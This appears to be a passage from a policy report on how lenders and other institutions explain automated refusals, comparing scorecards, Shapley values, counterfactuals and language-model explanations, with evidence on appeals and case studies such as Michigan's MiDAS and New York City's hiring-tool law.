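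This weakens Karlan and Kugelberg's claim that the mistakes only an explanation would catch are too rare to support a right to one. They could reply that the participants found their errors by reading their files, without any lender's explanation. The government could urge all Americans to check their credit reports, which are free, but most people need a reason to read one, and a refusal gives them that reason. They can also tell from the stated reason which line matters. The FTC's participants had an assistant beside them, so people reading alone would probably find fewer errors.

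A dispute doesn't always settle the matter either. The FTC later followed up with 121 participants whose disputes the bureaus had not resolved in their favour. Nearly 70% still believed some of the information was wrong, and about half of those planned to give up the dispute.

There is more encouraging evidence on whether people improve their credit when they learn more about it. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021) ran a field experiment with more than 400,000 people who had student loans from the lender Sallie Mae. Some received quarterly emails telling them that they could log in to see their FICO score, the most widely used American credit score. These borrowers made fewer late payments than the others, and their scores rose. In a survey, they were also less likely to overestimate their scores, which suggests that some people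 pay late because they think their credit is better than it is. With so many participants, even a very small improvement can be statistically significant.

Unlike refusal letters, the emails arrived every three months and went to people who already had a loan, at a time when nothing had gone wrong. They gave a number without reasons, whereas a refusal letter gives reasons and usually a number too. A refusal may also correct someone's overconfidence even without reasons. The experiment therefore supports the idea that personal information about credit can change behaviour, but it can't show how much the reasons in a refusal letter add to the effect of the refusal itself.

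Neither study measured what refusal letters do. A lender could legally test this, because Regulation B already allows two kinds of letter. It could send the reasons at once to a random half of the people it refuses, send the other half only an offer to supply reasons on request, and compare how many in each group disputed something or got a loan within a year. This would measure the benefit of giving reasons without being asked, which would also be useful to know in Europe, where people mostly have to ask.

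All of this assumes that the reasons are right. *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, a 2013 article in Consumer Compliance Outlook, a Federal Reserve publication for banks, lists mistakes that examiners commonly found, including reasons that were inaccurate, ambiguous or confusing. Some lenders overlooked that an application was incomplete, and so sent the wrong notice or sent it late. Others left out the credit score because it wasn't the main reason for the refusal, although the law requires it whenever the score played any part. The article gives no figures, so these errors could affect one letter in ten or one in a thousand. It also predates most lenders' use of machine learning, which makes accurate reasons harder to produce and check. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows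 that accepted tests can give conflicting results on whether the same explanation is faithful to the model.

Lenders could also write better letters. In October 2020 the CFPB invited teams from the financial industry to redesign them for the screen. Some teams proposed adding steps to improve the applicant's chances next time, and others suggested videos or a chatbot to explain the decision. Advice on what to do next would fix the rule's main weakness for people who want to reapply. A chatbot could tell Ruth how much income would have been enough, which her letter leaves out. The bank would then have to make sure the chatbot's answers matched the real reasons for the model's decision, and in some states it would also have to tell her she was talking to a machine.

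### Seeing the file before the decision

The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives job applicants advance notice of a rejection, which borrowers don't get. An employer that intends to reject someone because of a background check or credit report must first give them a copy of the report and a written summary of their rights. If it then rejects them, it must also give them the ordinary notice.

| Rule | When the person hears | What she gets | What she doesn't get |
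| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for loans | Within 30 days of a complete application | The principal reasons, or an offer to supply them | The data behind the reasons |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act, for loans, insurance and rented homes | After the refusal | The bureau's name, any score used, and the right to a free report | The company's own reasons |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act, for jobs | Before the employer acts on the report, and again afterwards | A copy of the report and a summary of her rights | The employer's own reasons |

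If this rule applied to loans, Ruth's bank would have sent her the bureau's report before refusing her. She would have seen the default and sent proof that she had repaid the loan, and she might never have been refused on that ground. It is easier to persuade someone before they decide than to get them to reverse a decision. The early copy also removes several steps at which people drop out, since the applicant doesn't have to request her file or know that she may.

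The rule for employers also has weaknesses. Employers don't have to say which entry worried them, so an applicant with a ten-page report may respond to the wrong one. The Act doesn't say how long an employer must wait before rejecting her. FTC staff have treated five business days as reasonable, but a bureau normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute. The employer doesn't have to keep the job open until the bureau finishes, although it can accept the applicant's own proof in the meantime.

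There is a good reason to notify job applicants before a refusal but borrowers only afterwards. An employer who rejects one candidate gives the job to another, so a correction two months later comes too late. A bank can still make the loan just as easily by then. Lenders also decide many applications within minutes, and a waiting period would annoy borrowers who need money quickly. However, the argument about jobs also applies to rented homes, because a landlord who turns down a tenant lets the flat to somebody else. Like borrowers, tenants get notice only after the refusal.

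The rule on jobs covers reports that an employer gets from an outside company that compiles information on people, but not what the employer learns from its own interviews and tests. This boundary has become important as employers buy software-generated scores for applicants. In a 2024 circular, the CFPB took the view that the Act can cover such scores when an outside company supplies them. It withdrew that circular on the same day as the two on credit, but a court could still adopt its reasoning. Someone in Kyle Behm's position might then receive his "red" personality score from the employer before it rejected him, instead of hearing about it from a friend.

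## How is a reason drawn from a model, and when is it the true one?

A US lender has to state the principal reasons for a refusal, but a scoring model gives it only a number, so the lender has to work back from the number to the reasons. It can do this in several reasonable ways, which can produce different reasons for the same person even when the model is simple enough to check by hand.

### One scorecard, two main reasons

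Suppose Nadia applies for a credit card, and the lender uses a scorecard, a table that awards points for each fact about an applicant. The lender accepts anyone with a total of at least 100 points. All the numbers in this example are invented. Nadia owes a lot on her other cards, so she gets 20 points for her balances. Her credit history goes back only two years, so she gets 15 for its length. She gets another 25 for having made few recent applications. Her total is 60, so the lender refuses her.

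To decide what counted most against an applicant, the lender has to compare her points with other people's. Under the CFPB's commentary on Regulation B, it may compare them with the points of applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with those of all applicants.

| Factor | Nadia's points | Average of those who just pass | Her gap | Average of all applicants | Her gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
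| Card balances | 20 | 45 | 25 | 40 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 30 | 15 | 55 | 40 |
| Recent applications | 25 | 25 | 0 | 30 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 100 | 40 | 125 | 65 |

Compared with applicants who just pass, Nadia is furthest behind on card balances, so a lender using that comparison would give balances as her main reason. Compared with all applicants, she is furthest behind on credit history, because many of them have had credit for decades and pass easily. Two lenders with the same scorecard could therefore send her letters with different main reasons, and both letters would be true, since she lost points on both factors. With three factors this hardly matters, because a letter can mention both. But a real model may use dozens of factors, and letters rarely give more than four reasons, so the choice of comparison can determine which reasons the letter leaves out.

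Neither comparison shows what would have got her the card. If her score for balances rose to that of the average person who just passes, she would gain 25 points, reach 85, and be refused again. A counterfactual explanation would show that she was 40 points short and that 40 more for balances would have been enough. If the scorecard awards 60 points to people who owe almost nothing, she can get those 40 by paying off her cards. Forty more points for history would also have been enough, but she would have to wait years for them.

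Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, distinguish the two methods by purpose. Principal reasons justify a decision by showing which factors the lender counted against the applicant, while a counterfactual gives her guidance for future applications. They note that people choosing between these methods rarely discuss the choice or even notice they are making one.

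Some refusals can be explained without a comparison. If a lender automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy, the commentary requires it to give bankruptcy as the reason. If an applicant passes the scorecard and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons have to come from what the officer reviewed.

### Sharing out a joint effect

A scorecard adds up points, so anyone can see what each fact contributed. In many machine-learning models, the facts interact. For example, high card balances may matter little for someone with a twenty-year credit record but a great deal for someone with a two-year one, so the reasons can't be read from a table of points.

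A common solution is to calculate *Shapley values*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its members. The lender starts with a reference applicant, such as someone who barely passed, and replaces that person's facts with Nadia's one at a time, recording how much the predicted risk changes at each step. Because these changes depend on the order in which the facts are replaced, the lender averages the results over every possible order.

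Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Nadia's balances alone would raise the reference applicant's risk by 6 points, her short history alone by 2, and both together by 20. If the lender puts in her balances first, they account for 6 points and her history for the other 14. If it puts in her history first, that accounts for 2 points and her balances for 18. The averages are:

balances = ½ × 6 + ½ × (20 − 2) = 12

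history = ½ × 2 + ½ × (20 − 6) = 8

With *n* factors, the contribution of factor *j* is:

contribution of *j* = sum over every group *S* of other factors of [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *j*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *v*(*S*) is the rise in risk after the lender has put in the facts in group *S*, and |*S*| is the number of facts in the group. The factorial term is the share of all possible orders in which exactly that group comes before *j*. The contributions always add up to the whole difference between the two applicants, here 20 points, which makes the method attractive to lenders.

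The result still depends on the reference applicant. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, tested this on simulated credit records, where they had set the true rule for who defaults. They trained a model on the records and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs, comparing every refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. Choosing the 50 most similar to the refused applicant, instead of 50 at random, changed the main reason for 32% of applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true rule, while keeping the same 50 people, changed it for only about 7%. So the choice of comparison group affected the main reason more than the model's errors did.

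In the most pronounced case, an applicant had one seriously overdue account and was using 53% of her card limit. Compared with the randomly chosen group, her main problem was the overdue account, and her card borrowing counted very slightly in her favour. Everyone in the group more similar to her had also paid late at some point, but they used only 27% of their limits on average, so her card borrowing became the main reason. Both groups had only just passed, so a lender that decides to compare applicants with people who only just passed must still choose which of those people to use.

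### What a faithful letter would claim

A *faithful explanation* names the factors the model really used. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this requirement is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims, and they use US refusal letters to show how far a letter's purpose can determine that. They examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later sought to patent. It groups related facts into factors, calculates each factor's Shapley value against an approved reference profile, and names those with the largest values.

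They conclude that the reference should lie close to the approval line, because the letter explains why the lender refused someone it might have approved, and because applicants need to know where they fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but the researchers illustrated it with a favourable profile well above the line. By the same argument, the better comparison for Nadia's scorecard is the one that puts her balances first.

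Shanklin and colleagues leave open how a letter should treat joint effects. In their example, a short history and heavy card use together raise an applicant's risk by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. Shapley values split the 4 equally, 2 each, so a letter with room for two reasons would name missed payments and enquiries. But correcting either the card use or the history would remove the whole 4, more than correcting either reason in the letter. If the credit bureau had got the card-use figure wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

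Another method ranks factors by how much the risk would fall if only that factor changed. This can miss the reason for a refusal when a model applies one penalty to anyone who has either of two faults. If an applicant has both, correcting one changes nothing, so the method gives neither any weight. A lender could avoid some of these problems by naming the combination as a single reason, such as "heavy card use together with a short credit history". That would take up one line and let the applicant know to check both entries.

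The same difficulty affects tests of whether an explanation is faithful. One common test removes the factors the explanation names and checks whether the prediction changes. Another keeps only those factors and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Suppose Ruth's bank would have refused her for her income alone and also for the default alone, and its letter mentioned only her income. The letter would pass the second test, because her income was enough for a refusal, but fail the first, because the bank would still have refused her for the default.

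Ruth needs to know which of these things her letter means. If her income alone was too low for the loan, correcting the false default won't be enough. If the bank would have approved her without the default, she should call the credit bureau that afternoon. Her letter lists both reasons without explaining how they combine, although the bank could find out by running her application again with the default removed.

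### Explanation methods that contradict each other

Many data scientists use several explanation methods side by side. Two popular ones are SHAP, a family of programs for estimating Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple formula to how the model treats people similar to the applicant. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-one had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a refused loan where one method showed a bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against it.

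The researchers then compared six methods on four real data sets and found that they often disagreed, across many kinds of models. The researchers also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

These were data scientists trying to understand models, and some disagreement between methods that answer different questions is harmless. The disagreement becomes a problem when a lender has to choose which reasons to put in a letter. A lender that tries several methods can send the least embarrassing reasons, and the applicant cannot know that others existed. Lenders should therefore choose a method before they see its results and record the choice for examiners.

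### Searching for the nearest approval

A computer finds a counterfactual explanation by looking for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Wachter and colleagues described the result as the closest possible world in which the person gets a different score. As an optimisation problem, the search looks like this:

find the profile *x′* that makes distance(*x*, *x′*) as small as possible, provided that score(*x′*) reaches the pass mark and that *x′* matches *x* on everything the person cannot change

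Here *x* is the applicant's real profile. The last condition rules out impossible changes, such as becoming younger. Most of the difficulty is in defining "distance", because the definition determines whether a year in a job counts as a bigger change than a few thousand dollars of income.

Programs usually compare changes in different facts by how much each fact varies in the lender's data. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data make $5,000 of yearly income equivalent to a year in the same job, and another whose data make $10,000 equivalent to that year. Suppose an applicant would pass with either $8,000 more income or one more year in her job. The first lender would count the extra income as 1.6 years and advise her in its letter to wait. The second would count it as 0.8 years and advise her to earn more. Neither figure measures which change would be easier for her. Each lender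 would give the same advice to a nurse who can take extra shifts next month and a carer who can't leave home in the evenings.

This is one of the assumptions that Barocas and colleagues find behind both counterfactuals and principal reasons. Another is that a person can change each fact without affecting the rest of the file. If Ruth took a better-paid job, her length of employment would start again from zero. If she waited for a raise in her current job, it would grow along with her income, so she might need a smaller raise than the letter says. A letter also doesn't usually warn people what not to change. Someone who reads that she should earn more and owe less may change employers without knowing that the model counts length of employment.

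Lenders also have to assume that their advice fits the rest of a person's life. Someone who plans to change jobs for better health insurance would be unwise to stay because of a letter about a credit card. To give better advice, the lender would need to know about her health, family and plans, which most people would not want a lender to know. The lender could instead offer several counterfactuals and let her choose, as Wachter and colleagues suggested, or let her try out changes on a website. Lenders worry that this would eventually reveal the whole model, but two or three options in a letter would reveal little and would suit far more people than one.

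Models can behave oddly too. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that favours people with two to four years in their current job over people with five or more. A letter that gives "length of employment" as a reason would not tell an applicant whether she had stayed too briefly or too long. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on German credit data that rejected one applicant but would have accepted the same person for a slightly larger loan. Advising the applicant to ask for more money would be absurd, but the result would be excellent evidence for an applicant who wanted to argue that the model was unreasonable.

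The lender also chooses which approval to describe. An applicant told that $3,000 more income would get her a loan may not realise that the loan would carry a high interest rate, or that paying off debts would have got her a much lower one. The lender could describe the loan that earns it the most money, and the letter would still be accurate.

Advice can also stop working because lenders regularly retrain their models, and very different models can predict defaults about equally well. *ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) searches for the smallest change that would satisfy every model in a mathematical approximation of this group of similarly accurate models. For Nadia this might mean aiming for 110 points instead of 100, a safer target but harder for her to reach. Wachter and colleagues proposed treating a counterfactual as a promise, so that a lender would have to approve anyone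 who made the changes it had recommended, even if its model had changed in the meantime. A promise with an expiry date seems fairer than a larger target, because the lender controls the model and can plan for the change.

The choice of search method can also affect some groups more than others. Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, compared three methods on five data sets, mostly about credit. One method finds the most similar person whom the model accepted and uses that person's profile as the applicant's target. With this method, disadvantaged groups, such as women or younger borrowers, had to make larger changes than others. With a method that searched freely through possible profiles, the changes were almost the same size for each group. Making a model's approvals fairer didn't reliably make the advice fairer, and one common way of adjusting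 the training data widened the gap.

### A true reason that doesn't help, and a helpful one that hides

When an application fails for several separate reasons, an applicant who is told only one of them can fix it and still be refused. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, had 20 language models explain refusals under seven sets of rules, including the US rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid. The rules determined the decisions, and the models only explained them. In one case, a family was ineligible for public housing both because its assets exceeded the limit and because it owned a suitable home. One model correctly gave the assets as a reason but left out the home, so a family that reduced its savings and applied again would be refused a second time.

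Advice on how to reverse a refusal works only if it covers at least one fact in every separate reason for the refusal. Among the explanations of refusals with several reasons, 17,859 gave at least one reason completely and correctly. In 37% of these, changing everything the explanation mentioned would still not have reversed the decision. Checking whether the stated reason was true was no better than chance at distinguishing advice that worked from advice that didn't. The best models gave workable advice in 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons, but even strong models often failed to do so when there were four or more reasons. Asking a model to list every rule that led to the refusal helped.

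The opposite problem, in which correct advice hides discrimination, is more serious. Suppose a lender's model illegally takes 30 points off every woman's score. A woman who scores 90 is refused, and her letter says that paying off one card would earn her the 10 points she needs. If she does this, she will get the loan. But the letter doesn't tell her that a man with the same record would have scored 120 and been approved. Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactuals can hide discrimination in this way because they highlight whatever is easiest to change, and people can't change their race or sex. They can also mislead applicants into thinking that the outcome was under their control.

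Principal reasons should do better, since US lenders may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. But a lender that discriminates has a motive to name an innocuous factor instead, which is one reason Shanklin and colleagues insist that letters be faithful. The lender can hide discrimination more easily by choosing a convenient explanation method. Krishna and colleagues cite research showing that people can also manipulate LIME and SHAP. Both methods test a model on artificial profiles, so a dishonest lender could build a model that detects these profiles and treats only them fairly.

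An examiner with access to the model can change the sex in a woman's file to male and see whether the score changes. This shows whether the model uses sex directly, but not whether it infers sex from other facts, such as where she shops. To detect that, the examiner needs the outcomes of many applicants.

### When a language model explains its own decision

A lender can also ask a large language model to judge an application and write the letter. The letter may read better than a standard form, but nothing guarantees that it reflects how the decision was made. The model writes its explanation as it writes any other text, by producing words that plausibly follow what came before, and it can do this without using the calculation that led to the refusal. Because it was trained on many documents about why banks refuse loans, it can supply a sensible reason even when something quite different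 determined the outcome. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also points to models' tendencies to please the reader and to make things up, and argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit explanations of this kind.

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) compared four small open models' accounts of how they made estimates with measurements of how they made them. The models estimated the chance that a company would go bankrupt, that a borrower would repay, or that a financial worker's licence would lapse. The researchers used SHAP to measure whether each fact in the records pushed the estimates up, pushed them down or made little difference, and asked the models the same question. When the models had to give a reason for their answer, they matched the measurement for between 29% and 57% of the facts, depending on the model, compared with 33% for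 guessing. The researchers suspect that the models were responding to the names of the facts, for example by treating "profit" as a good sign regardless of how they had used the figure.

This evidence is limited because much stronger models exist now and SHAP is one of the methods that can disagree with others. The researchers also asked the models about each fact in general, whereas a refusal letter concerns one person's case.

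*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found more encouraging results. It tested whether reading a model's explanations helped other models predict what it would do. The explanations helped for every model tested, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. So the explanations do contain information about how a model decides. That isn't enough for a refusal letter, because the law requires the reasons to be accurate for each applicant, and even for the best models about two-thirds of the wrong predictions stayed wrong.

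A lender can reduce the risk by using a scoring model to decide, calculating the reasons from that model, and using the language model only to put them into clear English. Arunkumar V likewise recommends building explanations from the rules or program that made the decision, then checking whether acting on them would work. A strong language model did this check well when asked directly whether the advice would succeed. If the language model makes the decision, the lender should at least change the fact given as the reason, run the application again and see whether the answer changes. It would have to repeat the test several times, since a language model may give different answers to the same question.

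### Models simple enough to read

Lenders could avoid much of this by using models that people can read directly. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, distinguishes interpretable models, which a trained person can follow from the facts to the result, from "black boxes", which need a separate program to explain them. Nadia's scorecard is interpretable. If she asks how the lender arrived at 60, an employee can show her three numbers. The table is the model, so the lender doesn't have to approximate it, and an examiner could spot within a minute any explanation that contradicts it.

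Górski thinks that explanations of complicated models often give consumers either too little information or formulas they can't use, so companies comply on paper without informing anyone. He would require lenders to justify their decisions by legal and social standards, not just describe how the software works. This would help applicants judge whether a rule was acceptable. But a reason that justifies a refusal may not be the one that caused it, so Ruth would still need to know what the model used.

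The main objection to simple models is that they may be less accurate. Krishna and colleagues note that complex models such as deep neural networks often do better. A less accurate model reduces the lender's profit and also refuses more applicants who would have repaid, most of whom would rather have the loan than a clear explanation of why they were refused.

How much accuracy a lender gives up by using a simple model depends on its data. Turbal and colleagues point out that when many models perform equally well on a problem, some of them may be simple. A lender can find out by training both kinds on the same past loans and testing them on loans that neither has seen. Suppose that out of 10,000 applicants, a complex model wrongly refuses 300 people and a simple scorecard wrongly refuses 305. If the lender sends 3,000 refusal letters, and one in fifty would give a wrong main reason under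 the complex model, the scorecard wrongly refuses five more people but spares 60 from trying to fix the wrong thing. A refusal is worse than a misleading letter, but a misleading letter can also lead to someone being refused the next loan. If the scorecard wrongly refused 400 people, it would be hard to defend.

The lender may also be able to narrow the gap while keeping a readable model. If short credit histories make high balances riskier, the scorecard can have a separate line for people with both, and the letter can name that line. Under Colorado's draft rules, a company that can't accurately state why its software refused someone would break the law, however accurate the software is, so some lenders may find it easier to choose the readable model.

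Nadia's case shows that a readable model does not determine which comparison a lender should use. The CFPB could settle this by requiring lenders to compare a rejected applicant with applicants who just passed. It could also ask lenders to state how many points short the rejected applicant was.

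## Do notices and explanations lead people to challenge decisions, and do the challenges succeed?

A notice helps to correct a wrong decision only if the person reads it, sees a ground for a challenge, files the challenge and wins. Some people drop out at each step, so the number of corrections is a product:

corrected decisions = wrong decisions × share who read the notice × share of readers who see a ground × share of those who file × share of filers who win

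Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people. Of these, 60% read the letter, 50% of those readers see a ground for a challenge, 20% of those file one, and 70% of those who file win. These rates are invented. The lender then corrects 42 refusals. The table shows the result when one rate changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Refusals corrected |
| --- | --- |
| None | 42 |
| Every applicant reads the letter | 70 |
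| Every reader sees a ground | 84 |
| 60% of those who see a ground file, instead of 20% | 126 |
| Every challenge succeeds | 60 |

An improvement helps most at the step where most people drop out. With these numbers, a letter that everybody read would correct 28 more refusals, while an easier appeal form that tripled the number of filers would correct 84 more. The figure for the form is probably too high, because the 120 extra people who file may have weaker evidence than those who would have filed anyway. If they won half as often, the form would correct 42 more refusals instead of 84.

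An AI-interaction notice has almost no bearing on whether to challenge a decision, since knowing that a machine answered her questions gives Ruth no ground for disputing a refusal. It matters only when a program discourages people from appealing, as the fake caseworker Daniel could have done. An automated-decision notice lets people know there is something to ask about, but it normally arrives before anyone has made a mistake. A decision explanation can supply a ground for a challenge, and a convincing one may also make people more willing to file. Whether they win depends mostly on who hears the challenge and what evidence they can get.

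### What happens to health insurance denials

The best figures on how often people challenge decisions and win come from American health insurers, which must give a reason for a denial and explain how to appeal. The figures don't separate decisions by software from decisions by staff, so they are evidence about how people respond to denials in general.

Many older Americans choose private Medicare Advantage plans instead of the government's own Medicare insurance, and these plans require advance approval for some treatments. In 2024 the plans fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests for approval, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

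Appeals are much rarer among people who buy their own insurance on the federal website HealthCare.gov. According to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), insurers there denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks. Customers appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, and the insurers upheld about two-thirds of those appealed.

| For every 1,000 denials in 2024 | Appealed | Reversed on appeal |
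| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicare Advantage, requests for advance approval | 115 | 93 |
| HealthCare.gov plans, claims after treatment | About 3 | About 1 |

The two rows differ partly because of what is at stake. A patient whose insurer won't approve an operation still needs it, and her surgeon's office has a reason to help her appeal. When an insurer denies a claim after treatment, the dispute is about who pays. A quarter of the reasons that HealthCare.gov insurers reported for such denials were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and a clinic can often fix those by sending a new claim. So the 997 denials that weren't appealed don't necessarily mean that 997 people gave up.

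The high success rate of Medicare Advantage appeals doesn't mean that four-fifths of all denials were wrong. People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, and KFF notes that some reversals may only mean that the first request lacked a document. But even a low error rate would matter among the roughly 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed. If those were only a quarter as likely to be reversible as the appealed ones, appeals would have overturned about 730,000 of them, roughly twice as many as appeals did overturn.

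The share of people who appeal varied widely among the large Medicare Advantage insurers, from 1.6% at Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, to 19.9% at CVS. The reason for the difference isn't clear from the data, but it could be the kinds of treatment denied, the paperwork, or how hard doctors push.

The newest figures cover 2025 and only the largest insurers. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that these insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately run Medicaid plans (Medicaid is the programme for people on low incomes), and 43% in HealthCare.gov plans. The Medicare Advantage figure is lower than the 80.7% for 2024, but the two datasets cover different insurers and count different requests, so this may not be a real decline.

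The gap between the programmes is more informative. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The other two programmes have no automatic outside review of medical questions. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this difference makes Medicare Advantage insurers review first appeals more carefully. If so, outside review helps even patients whose cases never reach that stage. But the patients and treatments also differ between the programmes, so the comparison is not conclusive.

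HealthCare.gov customers whose appeals are rejected can sometimes get an outside review, but they have to request it. They did so in at least 5,881 cases in 2024, about 4% of the denials that insurers had upheld. Many don't know they have this option. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to an outside appeal, compared with 34% of customers of HealthCare.gov and similar marketplaces.

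The reasons insurers give the government are also uninformative. "Other" was the most common category, at 36%. The letters to patients may be more specific, but an official would learn very little from these reports about why people lose.

### Michigan and Houston

In two American cases, people had no usable way to check automated decisions. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. It compared claimants' reports with employers' reports and treated many differences as dishonesty. It also spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month period, which made honest people appear to have hidden income in weeks when they had earned nothing. Australia's welfare algorithm made the same kind of mistake.

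The system sent suspects a questionnaire, often through an online account that they had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If they didn't answer within ten days, it found them guilty of fraud. The letter that followed accused them of intentionally misleading the agency but didn't explain what they had misreported. They had 30 days to appeal. The penalty was four times the disputed amount plus interest, and the state took it from wages and tax refunds. Some people first learned of the accusation when the state took their money.

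The agency later reviewed the cases and found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings made by the software alone were wrong. Most of the people affected therefore had strong grounds for appeal, but the notice often didn't reach them, and those who read it couldn't tell what to disprove. Publishing the method would have helped, as it did in Australia.

Staff were involved in another 22,589 findings, of which 44% were wrong. Human involvement roughly halved the error rate but still left it far too high. It also makes decisions harder to challenge in one way. Huang and Grote point out that when a person has the final say, whoever contests the decision also needs to know how that person used the machine's recommendation. The agency refunded about $21 million, and in 2022, nine years after the system started, the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

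Houston's school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that estimated how much each teacher had raised pupils' test scores. Teachers knew their scores, the general method, and that the district wanted to dismiss most teachers with low ratings. But SAS kept its code and calculations secret, the district didn't check the scores, and an expert working for the teachers couldn't reproduce them.

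The teachers' union sued. In May 2017 a federal judge ruled in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* that the claim of unfair procedure could go to trial. A score could be wrong because of a typing mistake or a fault in the code, and a teacher had no meaningful way to find out. Correcting one score could also change others, which gave the district a reason to leave errors alone. The judge rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims. That autumn the district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

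The usual explanation of a decision would not have helped the Houston teachers. "Your pupils improved less than we predicted" is specific and may well have been the real reason, but a teacher can't dispute a prediction without the pupils' records and the calculation behind it. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, calls this "explanation without evidence" and treats it as a separate failure from having no reason at all.

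Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 19 countries between 2012 and 2025. The people affected won or obtained a substantial settlement in 101 of the 109 finished cases where they had at least some evidence about how the system behaved. They succeeded in one of the 11 finished cases where they had no such evidence.

Much of the gap is almost certainly due to selection, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers take cases they expect to win, and people with no evidence seldom find a lawyer. The coding is also a problem. Stewart counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could state a specific, testable claim about a system, such as that it penalised applicants over 50, so a strong case could count as a case with access because it was strong. One researcher did all the coding, and 17 of the 28 cases without access were still running. The figures are good evidence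 that people can win when they have something to show a judge, but we can't tell from them how many of the others would have won with the same material.

Access to evidence doesn't help if the law gives people no claim. All six of Stewart's cases against online platforms failed despite full scrutiny of the algorithm, because a US statute, Section 230, shields platforms from many lawsuits.

A challenge can succeed with little evidence. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 after the federal job-discrimination agency accused it of using software that rejected older applicants. According to the agency's complaint, a woman whom the company had turned down applied again with the same details but a later date of birth, and was offered an interview. She found the decisive evidence herself, without any notice or explanation. Most applicants wouldn't think to do this, and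 a bank that verifies identities would treat a false date of birth as fraud.

### New York City's notice to job applicants

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to notify job applicants about automated tools but gives rejected applicants no right to learn why they were rejected. It applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for differences between sexes and ethnic groups, and must publish a summary. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses.

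In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites and job pages of 391 employers for these documents a few months after enforcement began. The students searched as a determined applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city.

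The low count doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers emailed to applicants. Some employers may not have used such software. Others had decided that the law didn't cover theirs, because it applies only if the software's output counts for more than any other factor or overrides a human conclusion. Two employers could therefore use the same program and only one would owe applicants a notice. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no notice can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law.

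The notices that did exist were hard to find. Some were in website footers and others were in careers FAQs or downloadable files, often among privacy notices and diversity statements. Only three notices mentioned the kinds of data the tool collected. The audit reports gave ratios between groups with little explanation, and hardly any applicant could have used them to decide whether to apply.

Lawyers disagree about what a notice allows an applicant to do. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a right to "opt out" by requesting another selection process. But as Wright and colleagues explain, the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability. The city's own guidance, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), supports their reading, since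 it requires only that the notice include instructions for requesting an accommodation under other laws. Most people can therefore avoid the software only by not applying.

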